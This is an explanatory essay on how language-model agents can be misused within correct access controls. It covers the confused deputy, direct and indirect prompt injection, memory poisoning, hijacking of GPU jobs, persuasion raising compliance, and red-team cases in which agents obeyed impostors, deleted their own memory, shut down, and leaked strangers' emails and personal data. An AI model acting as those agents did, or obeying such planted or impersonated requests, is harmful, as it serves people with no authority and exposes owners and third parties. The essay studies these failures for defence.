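# Behavioural vulnerabilities of language-model agents that access controls do not remove

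## What access controls do for an agent and what they leave open

A language-model agent is a language model that works on a task over several steps by calling tools, such as an email account, a command shell or a payment service. Companies use agents to answer customers, write and run code, and move data between systems. Because an agent can take actions as well as write text, its owner has to decide which data and tools it may use. Owners usually do this with access controls, which are rules about which identities may perform which operations on which data or tools. Software outside the model enforces these rules.

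Access control is an old and well-understood part of computer security, but it doesn't stop an agent from using its permissions for someone who has no right to ask. This can happen even when the agent has exactly the permissions its owner intended and every rule works correctly. The problem matters more for agents than for most programs.

### How an agent works

*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes agents as AI models that act for people by calling tools repeatedly in a loop. A person states a task in ordinary language. The model receives the task and a description of each available tool, and it produces either an answer or a tool call, a short structured text that names a tool and gives its arguments, such as a recipient or an amount. The model cannot run the call itself. The harness, the ordinary software around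 the model, runs it, adds the result to the model's input and runs the model again. Hugging Face's glossary, *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right*, defines the harness as the loop that calls the model, handles its tool calls and decides when to stop. The harness also assembles the model's input and stores its memory between sessions.

Everything that can influence the model at a given step has to fit in its context window, the stretch of text it can process at one time. Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, write the step as

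*a*ₜ ~ *f*( · | *p*, *Tr*ₜ₋₁, *M*ₜ)

where the next action *a*ₜ is a sample from the model *f*, given the user's prompt *p*, the trajectory *Tr* of earlier actions and their results, and the memory *M* that persists across tasks. Tool results belong to the trajectory. An email that the agent opened two steps ago therefore stands in the same input as the owner's instructions, and either can change which tool call comes next.

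The requester is the person or program whose request the agent is acting on. With a personal assistant the requester is usually the owner, but in a company it often isn't. Most of the problems arise when the requester isn't the owner.

In this example, Ana administers a company assistant with four tools. Ben is an employee who may use the assistant but has no right to issue refunds. Carla is an outside customer who can only write to the company's shared mailbox.

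| Tool | What the access rules let the assistant do | What Ana wants it for |
|---|---|---|
| Shared mailbox | Read every message | Finding out what customers need |
| Refunds | Pay out up to $200 per refund | Customers with a valid claim, on the word of support staff |
| GPU jobs | Submit jobs to the company's graphics processors, the chips that train machine-learning models | The company's own training runs |
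| Memory file | Read and write notes | Facts that help with later tasks |

Ana chose each permission deliberately, and each works as she configured it.

### Access control and its two principles

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three terms that people often confuse. Authentication establishes who is making a request. Authorisation determines whether that party may take the requested action. Access control is the machinery that expresses and enforces that decision.

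Access controls come in several forms, and most companies combine them. Role-based rules attach permissions to roles, so support staff can have a role that allows refunds while engineers have one that doesn't. An access control list is attached to an object and names everyone who may use it. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) defines a capability as an unforgeable ticket that proves its holder may use the object it names, so the system guarding the object can check the ticket without looking up the holder. A sandbox confines a program to certain directories, commands or network addresses. A scoped credential is a token that allows only some of a service's operations. For example, an agent whose token has only the scope email.send can send mail but cannot read a calendar.

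Engineers still follow two principles from Saltzer and Schroeder's paper when they use all of these controls. Least privilege means each program and each user gets only the permissions the job requires. Complete mediation means the system checks every access to every object. Saltzer and Schroeder recommended least privilege primarily because it limits the damage from an accident or error, though people sometimes claim more for it.

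Agents make both principles harder to apply. A conventional phone app does a fixed set of things, so its developer can list the permissions it needs in advance. An agent's job changes with each request. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of a browser agent asked to comment on a particular issue in GitLab, a site where programmers track their work. The agent needs to open that issue and write in one box. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the agent only needs to read it. The smallest sufficient set of privileges isn't known until the task is, so a company that grants permissions once, at set-up, ends up granting whatever any future task might need.

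A more mundane difficulty with complete mediation is that the checks are often in the wrong place. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Ring-0 by Default*, ran experiments on three coding agents (Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI) and found that access checks sit in individual tools, so a write that the file tool refuses still goes through the shell. They also looked in deployed agents for 116 protection and management mechanisms from operating-systems textbooks. By their judgement, 11 carry over intact and 65 are missing, and most of the missing ones are protection mechanisms. Their experiments test whether a boundary holds and don't measure how often attacks succeed, but a boundary that another tool can bypass is a defect whatever the success rate.

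Defects like that are failures of enforcement, and better engineering can close them. Suppose Ana has closed them all.

### The confused deputy

Security engineers have known for decades that a system can produce a wrong result even when its permissions are correct. The standard account is *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988), a "nearly true story" from about 1977 at Tymshare, which sold time on shared computers.

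Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates source code, in a directory called SYSX. Users could run it and name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also collected statistics on how people used the language and wrote them to a file in SYSX, so Tymshare gave it a licence to write files in that directory. The company's billing records were in the same directory. A user learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the file for debugging output. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had a licence to write in SYSX, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

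Hardy considers the obvious fixes, and none of them works. The compiler could refuse to write outside the user's own directory, but users had good reasons to send output elsewhere. It could reject the name SYSX, but that name didn't exist when the code was written, and someone with proper access to SYSX might want output there. Rejecting the name of the billing file would protect only one of several sensitive files. The code for writing output had been correct until Tymshare gave the compiler its licence.

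Hardy argues that the compiler had authority from two sources, the user who ran it and the licence, and no way to state which one it was using. Tymshare added a system call that let a program choose between its two authorities, but some applications soon needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities. The user hands the compiler a capability to the output file, and the compiler holds its own capability to the statistics file. A user who cannot write to the billing file has no capability to hand over, so the attack fails without anyone checking a file name.

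The pattern occurs wherever one program acts on behalf of another. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (2026) describes an Android app that has no permission to see the phone's location but gets it through the system settings app, which has that permission.

Siu and colleagues put the idea in formal terms for agents. They define a relation *R* of permitted pairs: (*x*, *y*) is in *R* when *x* has permission to access or influence *y*. A confused deputy occurs when the agent accesses a target at an authenticated user's request and

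(user, target) ∉ *R*, but (agent, target) ∈ *R*.

Suppose an employee asks an agent for everyone's salary. The agent has access to the personnel database but the employee does not, so if the agent runs the query, the employee gets the benefit of the agent's access. *Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) defines this problem slightly more precisely. It treats a privilege as a pair of an operation and a resource, which helps when someone may view refunds but not issue them. It also requires that the deputy, here the agent, act as a consequence of the user's request.

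Both definitions are too broad, though. Every time a Tymshare user ran the compiler, it wrote to the statistics file. The user had no right to write there, but the compiler did, and the user's command caused the write. This meets both definitions, yet the compiler was doing its job. Similarly, Carla has no access to the refund system, but if she sends in a valid claim and a member of support staff approves it, her request leads to a refund she could never have issued herself. Deputies are meant to use their authority on behalf of others in this way. Distinguishing a write to the billing file from one to the statistics file requires knowing what the owner wanted, and the permission relation does not contain that information.

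### Actions that the rules allow and the owner did not intend

The gap can therefore be defined by the owner's intention. Let *P* be the set of actions that the access rules allow the agent, and let *I*(*u*, *g*) be the actions that the owner intends it to take for requester *u* and purpose *g*. The residual is

*P* \ *I*(*u*, *g*),

the actions that the agent's permissions allow but that its owner did not intend for this requester and this purpose. A residual behavioural vulnerability is a way to make the agent take one of them. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) has the short version: "The agent is authorized; the use is not intended."

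The definition has to include both the requester and the purpose. A $150 refund to the same customer can be fine when a member of support staff requests it for a valid claim, but wrong when Ben requests it as a favour. Siu and colleagues describe a related category, capability misuse, in which the agent takes a permitted action that does not serve the user's task, such as a cooking assistant looking up medical records when the user only wanted recipes. That category would miss Ben's case, because the refund serves his request but fails Ana.

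What access controls leave open always depends on the rules, and finer rules leave less open, so there is a good deal of truth in the objection that the problem is only coarse rules. If Ben should not get refunds through the assistant, Ana should write a rule against it, and that gap closes. According to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), Claude Code asked for human approval before running many commands that could send data to unknown places, but let one network diagnostic command run without approval. A hidden instruction in a code file was enough to leak secret keys through that command. A better list of commands would have stopped the leak.

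But someone has to write the rules that access controls enforce. Surapani and colleagues point out that a user who tells an agent to "triage these tickets" has stated a goal without specifying, in terms a machine can use, which records, recipients or time limits they had in mind. A scope such as email.send does not specify the task or the recipient either. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues strongly for enforcement outside the model, but lists verifying that a policy captures what people meant by it as an open research problem. Some intentions also depend on facts that access rules cannot check. Ana wants the assistant to pay valid claims, but permissions cannot establish whether Carla's parcel arrived broken. Standards are unsettled too. In February 2026, the US standards institute NIST was still asking the public how organisations should authorise agents and what controls would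 limit prompt injection (NIST, 2026).

### Prompt injection

Ben can speak to the assistant, but Carla can reach it only through what it reads. Prompt injection means giving a model adversarial instructions, either directly, as a user of the system, or indirectly, through content the model reads while working. David C's December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, gives the example of a job candidate who has no access to a recruiter's screening tool but hides a line in a CV telling the tool to approve it.

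David C's title refers to an older attack, in which someone types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Programmers can prevent that attack because a database can receive the command and the user's data separately and never interpret the data as a command. A language model has no such separation, because it predicts the next token (a fragment of text) from all the text so far, whoever wrote it. David C concludes that prompt injection may never have a complete fix, and he proposes treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A classical confused deputy can be repaired, as Hardy's was, but the repair depends on a program that reliably picks the right capability for each act. In an agent, a model picks the capability, and its choice depends on the text it is given.

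An agent should follow some of the instructions it finds in outside text. Siu and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to follow a recipe from a website. The oven temperature on that page is an instruction from a stranger, and the agent ought to follow it. They define an indirect injection as an instruction that comes from an unauthenticated source and leads to an action that does not serve the user's task. A direct injection comes from an authenticated user whose instructions conflict with those of the system's developer. Ana's assistant has to distinguish legitimate requests from injections all day, since customers' emails are full of requests and it should help to meet some of them.

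### Three failures with every permission in order

Ben asks the assistant to refund $180 on an order that a friend of his placed. The assistant calls the refund tool, and the payment system issues the refund because the request comes from the assistant and is below $200. This is privilege escalation, because Ben used the agent to get an effect he had no right to obtain directly. On a system such as Linux, a user who wants more privileges typically has to find a bug, but Ben only had to ask. If Ana had written in the assistant's instructions that refunds are for support staff, and Ben had talked the assistant into ignoring that line, it would be a direct prompt injection. Without that line, the model granted a request and there was no injection. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that developers generally do not train models to question a user's authority. Saltzer and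 Schroeder wrote in 1975 that an intruder may be an otherwise legitimate user of the system, as Ben is here.

Carla sends an email stating, as if it were company policy, that her orders qualify for refunds without a returned item. While going through the mailbox for another task, the assistant saves this rule to its memory file as a useful fact. Two weeks later, a member of support staff who is authorised to issue refunds asks the assistant to deal with the week's claims. The assistant consults its notes and pays Carla. This is instruction poisoning, the planting of text in stored material that the agent later follows as an instruction. The formal test for a confused deputy does not catch it, because this time the requester's right, (support staff, refund system), is in *R*. The problem is where the rule came from, but by then the email is two weeks old and the rule looks like any other note.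 *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes a similar real attack on the ChatGPT app for Mac, in which an untrusted document or website planted instructions in the app's memory feature, and the app then sent the user's later conversations to the attacker's server.

The formal framework is less clear about this case than about Ben's. Siu and colleagues discuss a recipe page whose text tells a shopping agent which payment card to use. They count that as a violation even though the purchase serves the user's task, because only the user should choose the card. Yet their combined formula allows an unauthenticated source whenever the action serves the task, and paying a refund while dealing with refunds arguably serves the task. That leaves only the formula's data-flow condition to catch Carla's rule. This condition requires every source of a tool call's arguments to have permission to influence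 their destination. Checking it would take a reliable way to trace each argument to its origin, and Siu and colleagues acknowledge that real systems only approximate the ideal tracing they specify.

In her other email, Carla asks for computing time, describing a training job of hers as one the company has agreed to run. The assistant submits it to the GPU cluster, which correctly confirms that the assistant may submit jobs. No secret gets out and no record changes, but the company pays for Carla's training run. This is a form of resource abuse called hijacking, in which the attacker benefits from the resource, as opposed to exhaustion, in which the attacker uses it up to deny it to others. Siu and colleagues leave resource exhaustion out of their framework because, they say, standard system-level measures largely deal with it. That seems fair, since a quota on jobs can prevent much of it.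 A quota helps less against hijacking, because one job of ordinary size for the wrong person fits under any quota that lets the company's own jobs through.

### What access control achieves here

Ana's rules are still useful. Ben cannot get a refund of $5,000, because the payment system rejects the call however good his story is. Carla cannot have the assistant change the payroll or delete the order database, because it has no tool for either. These limits don't depend on the model's judgement, so they hold even if it misreads every email in the inbox.

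Access controls also let Ana work out in advance how much damage an attacker could do. David C's rule of thumb is to assume, as the worst case, that an attacker has direct access to the assistant's tools. That attacker could read the mailbox, issue refunds up to $200, submit GPU jobs and edit the notes. These actions could do harm, but the list is limited, and Ana can shorten it by removing permissions.

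The $200 cap applies to each refund, so fifty refunds can total $10,000. Surapani and colleagues name the lack of bounds on the total effect of many permitted actions as one of the main unresolved gaps in how companies authorise agents. Combining permissions also creates risks. The assistant cannot send email, but a GPU job with internet access could carry the mailbox's contents out of the company. Ana therefore has to consider the tools together when working out the worst case. A sandbox that cuts training jobs off from the network removes that route completely.

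Removing permissions beyond that point makes the assistant less useful. David C relays a rule from a discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. If this rule were applied strictly, the assistant would lose the refund tool, the GPU tool and its memory whenever it opened an email from Carla. She would get nothing out of it, but neither would an honest customer with a broken parcel unless another part of the system took over the claim. A limit on the assistant's own identity applies equally to Ben's refund and to one that support staff requested. Telling them apart requires per-call authorisation, in which a check outside the model examines each tool call's actual arguments and requester before the call runs.

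## Why an agent complies with people it should not serve

The permissions allowed Ben's refund, so the outcome depended on whether the model would make the call. Models do refuse some requests. In one experiment, an agent repeatedly refused to forge the sender of an email, yet an agent in the same experiment gave a researcher 124 records of other people's mail. Neither requester had a right to make the request, but the agents refused only the one that looked like wrongdoing.

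### The *Agents of Chaos* experiment

Both incidents come from *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), a February 2026 study in which twenty AI researchers tried for two weeks to break six agents. The agents ran on OpenClaw, an open-source framework that connects a model to messaging channels, memory files and a scheduler. Each had its own virtual machine, an email account and an account on Discord, a chat service where its owner and others could message it. The agents could use the command shell without restriction, in some cases with administrator rights, and could edit any file in their workspace, including their own instructions. Ash, Flux, Jarvis and Quinn used Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, while Doug and Mira used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

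Shapira and colleagues tried impersonation, social pressure, planted instructions and ways to exhaust the machines' resources, and found at least ten significant security breaches. The study shows that such failures happen but not how often, because the researchers did not count their attempts and left some of the unsuccessful ones out of the record. Several of them tried to impersonate an owner and failed before one succeeded. They followed the usual reasoning in penetration testing, that a single counterexample is enough to prove a vulnerability.

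The set-up was also unusually open. In a later web version, Shapira and colleagues add that they did not follow OpenClaw's security recommendations, under which its agents are not meant for several users and untrusted people should not have direct access to channels like Discord. The study is therefore a poor basis for judging OpenClaw. The openness matters less when judging how models treat strangers, because an assistant like Ana's is designed to deal with several people.

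### Training that rewards compliance

Developers train a language model to predict human text, then fine-tune it to follow instructions, partly by having people rate its answers. Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues think that both stages teach a model to give way to social pressure (*Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, 2026). Human text is full of people who defer to experts, return favours and stick to what they have agreed to, and raters reward answers that seem polite and cooperative. Meincke and colleagues call this the most plausible account but admit that they don't know exactly why persuasion works.

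Classic persuasion techniques can make language models more likely to comply with requests they should refuse. *Call Me A Jerk* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025) reports a preliminary study of 28,000 conversations with GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model. The researchers asked it to insult the user or explain how to make restricted substances, either plainly or with a persuasion technique such as an endorsement from a famous expert. Compliance was 33.3% for the plain requests and 72.0% for the persuasive ones. A harder test in 2026 used three newer models that reason before they answer (Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash) and paired every persuasive prompt with a control of similar length and tone. Over 126,000 conversations, persuasion raised compliance with requests for help making regulated substances from 35.3% to 51.3%. The effect was positive for all 21 combinations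 of model and technique, and statistically significant for 19. Claimed authority raised compliance from 25% to 35%, and getting the model to grant an easier, related request first raised it from 47% to 83%.

These percentages are a poor guide to how often a model complies in ordinary use, because the researchers picked substances for which the models sometimes refused and sometimes complied. The tests also used chat alone, without tools. But the comparison between matched prompts is sound, and it shows that cues with no bearing on a requester's rights can change a model's answer.

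*Agents of Chaos* describes an example of this in an agent called Ash, which had published a post naming six researchers in the lab without asking them. One of them, Alex, complained and then rejected every remedy as insufficient. Ash offered to remove Alex's name. It then deleted all the researchers' names from its memory files and showed a record of the changes, and finally it agreed to leave the server and stopped answering other users. At one point it offered to delete its whole memory file but withdrew the offer, which Alex treated as another lie.

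Shapira and colleagues think the pressure worked because Ash really had done something wrong. They also hypothesize that training for helpfulness and responsiveness to distress made the escalation possible. The pressure had limits, since Ash never gave up the whole memory file. When its owner, Chris, wrote that this was Ash's server and that it could throw out anyone who wanted it gone, Ash agreed at once to stay. So the model could put the owner first when the owner spoke up, but before that it had spent more than an hour bargaining away parts of Chris's system with someone who had no authority over it. Some developers train models to ignore instructions planted in the content they read, but Alex wrote to the agent directly in a public channel.

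### Instructions and data in one stream

Training matters more because the harness cannot give the model its owner's instructions in a form that nobody else could produce. As David C explained, a model has no separate channel for commands. At every turn, OpenClaw adds files to the model's context that name the owner and set out the agent's instructions, but these files are text like everything else there. A stranger's conflicting claim about who is in charge also arrives as text, and the model can verify neither the files nor the claim.

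Shapira and colleagues conclude that instructions and data are "fundamentally indistinguishable" to a language-model agent. Their own failed attacks suggest that this is slightly overstated. One researcher sent an agent fake configuration commands, instructions inside an image, and more than 14 variations on tags that claimed administrator status. The agent complied with none of them and described the tags as ordinary text. So a model can learn to treat some text as data, and can do it well when the forgery is obvious.

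A language model lacks the guarantee that a database gets from receiving commands and data separately. It infers from the content each time which text to treat as a command, and an attacker can keep looking for content that it misclassifies. If Ana writes in the assistant's instructions that refunds are only for support staff, that line restricts Ben only to the extent that the model applies it when he asks.

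### Authority inferred from wording

Since the model can't check who is speaking, it has to guess from names, tone and apparent familiarity with the work. Shapira and colleagues say that agents lack a "stakeholder model", meaning a coherent representation of whom they serve, whom else they deal with and what they owe to each. They write that, in practice, agents tend to satisfy whoever speaks most urgently, recently or coercively.

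An agent can accept weak evidence that someone is its owner. A researcher changed their Discord display name to that of the owner of an agent called Ash. In the channel where they had already been talking, Ash noticed that the account's permanent user ID did not match and refused. The researcher then opened a new private channel, where Ash had no record of the earlier exchange. There, Ash accepted the name and tone as proof of ownership and followed orders to delete its own memory and configuration files.

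Doug and Mira did better against a different trick. A researcher emailed them claiming to be their owner, Andy, and said that an impostor had taken over Andy's Discord and email accounts. Both agents refused to switch allegiance. Mira pointed to the urgency, the appeal to authority and the request to distrust established contacts as typical signs of social engineering, which means manipulating people to gain access.

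The agents reached the right answer, but their check was weak. Both asked for confirmation on Discord and took a reply from Andy's account as proof. Someone who had stolen that account would have given the same reply. Each agent also counted the other's agreement as support, although both were relying on the same account. They rejected all the other evidence the researcher offered, including photographs, so an owner who really had lost both accounts could not have regained access. Even so, a long-established account is better evidence than an email from an unknown address.

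Shapira and colleagues attribute the difference between this failed manipulation and Alex's success to tactics, since Doug and Mira recognised a familiar pattern while Alex had a real grievance. That is plausible, but the agents in the two cases also used different models, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the tactic from that of the model. The model doesn't explain every difference either, because Doug and Mira shared one, yet when a researcher asked both to move a file, Doug refused and Mira complied.

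### Refusals that depend on visible harm

Agents in the study refused requests mostly because the requests looked harmful or suspicious. Non-owners, including people the owner had never mentioned, asked the agents Doug and Mira to run shell commands, list directories and transfer data. The agents complied with most of these requests, even when there was no clear reason for them and they did not benefit the owner, but balked at handing over their configuration files.

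A technical fault had lost a researcher's message to the agent Ash. The researcher rejected each fix that Ash proposed, then accused it of violating privacy, and Ash apologised. The researcher said that time was short and asked for a table of all the emails since the previous day. Ash produced a file listing the senders, subjects and message IDs of 124 emails, most of them unrelated to the researcher. After a further request, it returned the text of nine unrelated emails.

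Blame and urgency may have helped the request succeed, but nobody tried it without them. Agents in the study also granted many plain requests from strangers. The request for a table of emails may simply have looked like office work.

Jarvis's case isolates the effect of wording better. The researchers had placed a fictional owner's social security number and bank details in an ordinary email about returning a pair of shoes. Jarvis refused a non-owner's direct request for the number but, when asked to forward the whole email, sent it with the number, bank account and medical details unredacted. The non-owner had no more right to the email than to the number inside it. Jarvis also gave this stranger information that it had withheld from the people configuring it. During setup, the researchers had instructed it to email certain information, such as the social security number, but it declined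 and they had to send it by hand.

A test without tools supports this. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, rewrote 265 refused requests for usable material, such as instructions or code, as requests for an explanation of the same topic. Of these, 263 were no longer refused. This shows how closely refusals follow the form of a request, although answering is often sensible because an explanation can do less damage than a working script. Ben's $180 refund has the same form as every proper refund the assistant has paid, so its form gives the assistant no reason to refuse.

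### An unauthorised act presented as part of the task

An attacker therefore has reason to make a forbidden act look like routine work. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) summarises a benchmark that measures how much this helps. The benchmark requests the same dangerous action through two kinds of injection. Naive injections crudely demand the action, while task-aligned injections present it as necessary to finish the user's task. The benchmark reports an attack success rate (ASR), the share of trials in which the model issues the unauthorised call or reproduces a planted marker. The harness blocks the real effect, so the ASR measures attempts rather than completed thefts.

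| Model | ASR, naive | ASR, task-aligned |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 | 28.3% | 100% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0% | 57.1% |
| Mistral Large | 2.7% | 45.9% |
| Latam-GPT, in English | 32.0% | 52.0% |
| Latam-GPT, in Spanish | 24.0% | 4.0% |

Someone who tested Gemma only with the naive injections would have concluded that it was immune. The Latam-GPT results are less clear, because the rise in English could be chance and the task-aligned attack did worse than the naive one in Spanish. Mellafe Zuvic leaves open whether the model is really more robust in Spanish, since the test used a compressed version that had to write out its tool calls as text, and formatting problems could have lowered the score.

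The task-aligned attack exploits an agent's need to act on some of what it reads. An agent paying an invoice, for example, should take the account number from the invoice. If an attacker has changed the number, the invoice still looks like part of the job. To detect the change, the agent would need the supplier's real account number, which it can't get from the invoice.

### Repeated attempts

An attacker who gets a refusal can try again. Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and that the attempts are independent. All *k* attempts then fail with probability (1 − *p*)ᵏ, so the chance of at least one success is

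1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

If each attempt independently has a 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 20 attempts succeeds is 64%. To keep that chance below 5%, an owner would need to reduce the success rate per attempt to about 0.26%, or roughly one in 390.

Attackers learn from earlier attempts, which is one reason real attempts are not independent. In *Disclosure Audits for LLM Agents* (first titled *Beyond Jailbreaking*), Das, Sandler and Fioretto (2025) had one language model try to extract a secret from another in conversations of up to 100 turns. The agent under attack had a person's private records, a task such as verifying an insurance claim, and a list of which facts it could disclose. The attacking model revised its approach after each answer. In the main experiments, both models were Qwen 2.5 32B, a mid-sized open-weight model.

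When the secret was a patient's family medical history, the most successful attacker got it in 75% of conversations. A simpler attacker, which made 100 separate single-message attempts and kept no memory of them, succeeded in 15% of cases. By the formula, 15% after 100 attempts corresponds to a *p* of about 0.16%, and 75% to about 1.4%. The comparison is rough because some conversations ended early and each figure is based on only 20 patients. Even so, adaptation seems to have helped the attacker far more than repetition. The agent could also reveal a secret without stating it. In a related test, it mentioned that a patient took an antidepressant, and the attacker correctly inferred depression.

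Das and colleagues also looked at how the risk changed during a conversation. If *P*ₜ is the share of conversations that have leaked by turn *t*, then

γₜ = 1 − (1 − *P*ₜ)^(1/*t*)

is the constant risk per turn that would have produced that share. With independent turns and a fixed *p*, γₜ would stay flat. In a scenario where the agent was scheduling a job interview, it peaked after 10 to 20 turns for an attacker working through a plan and then fell. For an attacker that improvised, it started high and declined.

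Das and colleagues suggest that the planning attacker may run out of new approaches. Another explanation is that the easy cases leak first, so the hard ones remain. This matters for the formula because an average *p* can hide large differences between targets. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success against half the targets and no chance against the other half, the average is 5%, but at least one of 20 attempts succeeds against only 44% of all targets.

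Earlier refusals also affect later answers. Jordan had nine current models refuse a large request and then gave them a smaller version of it. The questions asked for a negative opinion about some class of institution. Claude Opus 5 answered the smaller question 29.3% of the time when it came first and 65.8% of the time after refusing the larger one. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate fell from 58.8% to 43.3%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's fell from 24.7% to 1.7%. The direction of the change varied with model family, not capability. The effect may not extend far beyond opinion questions, since no model's answer rate rose significantly when Jordan repeated the test with refusals from public benchmarks.

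Jordan also found that first answering an innocent question on the topic made all nine models less compliant. In the experiments by Meincke and colleagues, first granting an easier version of the objectionable request made models much more compliant. Compliance therefore seems to depend on what the model agreed to earlier, and a friendly opening does not by itself increase it.

An attacker can sometimes choose whether attempts affect each other. They can stay in one conversation to keep the concessions the agent has already made, or open a new one, which may erase the agent's suspicions, as happened when the impostor moved to a private channel with Ash. The true risk can therefore be higher or lower than 64%, but a 5% failure rate on single attempts does not show that an agent is safe.

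### Whether stronger models are safer

The benchmark that Mellafe Zuvic summarises gives some evidence that paying for a better model helps. It tested 27 models with the task-aligned attack. The 12 cheaper models, which a company might use for large volumes of routine work, attempted the unauthorised action at a mean rate of 0.603, compared with 0.189 for the 15 flagship models. GPT-4o mini attempted it every time, and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview never did.

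The gap is large, but the two means have no confidence intervals, and both groups contain models with unusually high rates. So although flagships and cheaper models differ on average, price is a weak predictor of a particular model's rate. The cheaper models may also differ from the flagships in age and safety training, so the gap is not necessarily due to capability.

Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools*, found that injection attacks succeeded at very high rates against models generally considered capable. They built GrantBox, a test environment with 122 tools for managing cloud servers, databases, email and files. They gave each model 100 legitimate tasks and attacked each task with five injections, drawn at random from a set of 50. The agents worked either in ReAct mode, choosing each step after seeing the result of the last,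 or by writing a complete plan before starting.

| Model | ASR, step by step | ASR, plan first |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 90.2% | 71.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 94.6% | 74.6% |
| Qwen3-Max | 91.6% | 82.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 85.8% | 87.8% |

Zhang and colleagues suggest that capable models are easier to manipulate because they follow complex instructions better. Four models are limited evidence for this. They differ by less than nine points in the step-by-step mode, and their order nearly reverses when the agents plan first, with GPT-5 becoming the most resistant.

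The two studies' headline results conflict less than they appear to, because the studies tested different things. The 27-model sweep compared a group of cheap models with a group of expensive ones, and GrantBox had no such groups. GrantBox's tasks were long, needing 5.67 tools on average, and its tools acted on real services inside a container, while the sweep's tools were simulated. The sweep counted attempts by a fixed rule, but Zhang and colleagues do not define what counted as a success in GrantBox.

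The attacks also differed, but this does not easily explain the higher rates. A language model gave each GrantBox injection a plausible reason, but the pairing was random, so the reason was not tailored to the user's task. That should make the attack weaker than the sweep's. The harness probably matters a good deal, since planning first cut GPT-5's rate by 19 points with the same model. Zhang and colleagues warn that a fixed plan can also make it harder for an agent to handle unexpected situations.

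GrantBox offers some further evidence that agents refuse more often when the harm is visible. Attacks that tampered with a workspace, for example by mislabelling unfinished tasks, had the highest success rate in five of the eight combinations of model and mode. For GPT-5 working step by step, they succeeded 93.0% of the time, compared with 87.6% for attacks that destroyed data. The difference is small, and the models carried out most of the destructive requests too.

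Attackers can also use better models. When Das and colleagues changed only the attacking model, the leak rate was 55% with an 8-billion-parameter model, 65% with a 32-billion one and 90% with a 70-billion one. These figures again come from 20 patients, and the middle model belongs to a different family from the other two, so size may not fully explain the differences. Still, an owner who tests an agent against a small attacking model could easily underestimate how often it would leak data to a stronger one.

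## Finding where others can use the agent's permissions

A model's readiness to comply does harm only where the agent can do something for a person that the person isn't allowed to do alone. Before testing any model, Ana can find those places by listing who can supply text that the assistant reads and what the assistant can do.

### Comparing the agent's rights with those of its sources

Call anyone whose words reach the model a source. For a source *s* and an action *y*, meaning an operation on a particular resource, a possible route of privilege escalation exists when

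(*s*, *y*) ∉ *R*, but (agent, *y*) ∈ *R*,

where *R* is the relation of permitted pairs. This is the confused-deputy condition, extended from authenticated users to anyone who can get text into the context window.

Suppose Ben, an engineer, can submit GPU jobs from his own account but has no access to the shared mailbox, the refund system or the assistant's notes. Carla can send email to the mailbox but has no other access. Ana fills in one row for each of the assistant's permissions.

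| What the assistant can do | Could Ben do it himself? | Could Carla do it herself? | When Ana wants it to happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the shared mailbox | No | No | To find out what a customer needs |
| Refund up to $200 | No | No | When support staff approve a valid claim |
| Submit a GPU job | Yes | No | For the company's own training runs |
| Read and write notes | No | No | To keep facts that help with later tasks |

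Every "No" marks a route by which a misjudgement by the model would give somebody an effect they have no right to. Ana has seven such routes, and she can't close them all because every row also has a proper use. How much harm would follow from a misjudgement depends on further details. Ben gets the assistant's answers directly, so his route to the mailbox is enough to expose customers' messages. Carla would also need a way to get the messages out, such as a GPU job with internet access.

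The table needs a complete list of sources, and some are easy to miss. The memory file is a source as well as a tool, because a note based on Carla's email can bring her words into a session she has no part in. Web pages, tool results and messages from other agents are also sources. For each of these, Ana should record who could have written the text, since that may not be clear from the channel it arrived through.

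### A user with few rights and an agent with many

Ben's $180 refund is an example of the most direct way to use an agent's permissions. It is possible wherever people with different rights share an agent that acts under its own identity, and it doesn't require tricking the agent.

The table holds only if the assistant can tell Ben from Ana. If Ben can pass for Ana, he can ask for anything she can. In case study 8 of *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira et al.), the researcher fooled Ash in this way by using its owner's display name. The researcher had first asked Ash several times for sensitive information about other users, but Ash had refused and said that such requests should go to its owner.

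Besides losing its memory files, Ash complied with a request to shut down its system. Using a false name in a single conversation also let the researcher add instructions to Ash's context that changed its name and reassigned administrative access, and with it control of the agent.

Ash had caught the same impostor in an earlier channel by checking the account's permanent user ID, but in the new channel it had nothing to compare the ID with. Shapira and colleagues suggest writing the owner's ID into the agent's standing instructions so that it can check IDs in any channel. They note that this fix is specific to Discord and gets harder for an agent that works across several platforms, some of which may have no stable identifier. The fix also leaves the comparison to the model, which is open to persuasion. Ordinary code in the harness could compare the IDs instead.

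Ana should therefore treat each source as having the rights of anyone it could plausibly imitate. If staff can edit their display names in the company's chat, and the assistant identifies people by those names, she has to assume that Ben can make every request that she can.

### One agent's trust in another

Companies often divide work among several agents and give each only the tools for its part. A request can still gain permissions when one agent passes it to another, so this division doesn't ensure least privilege.

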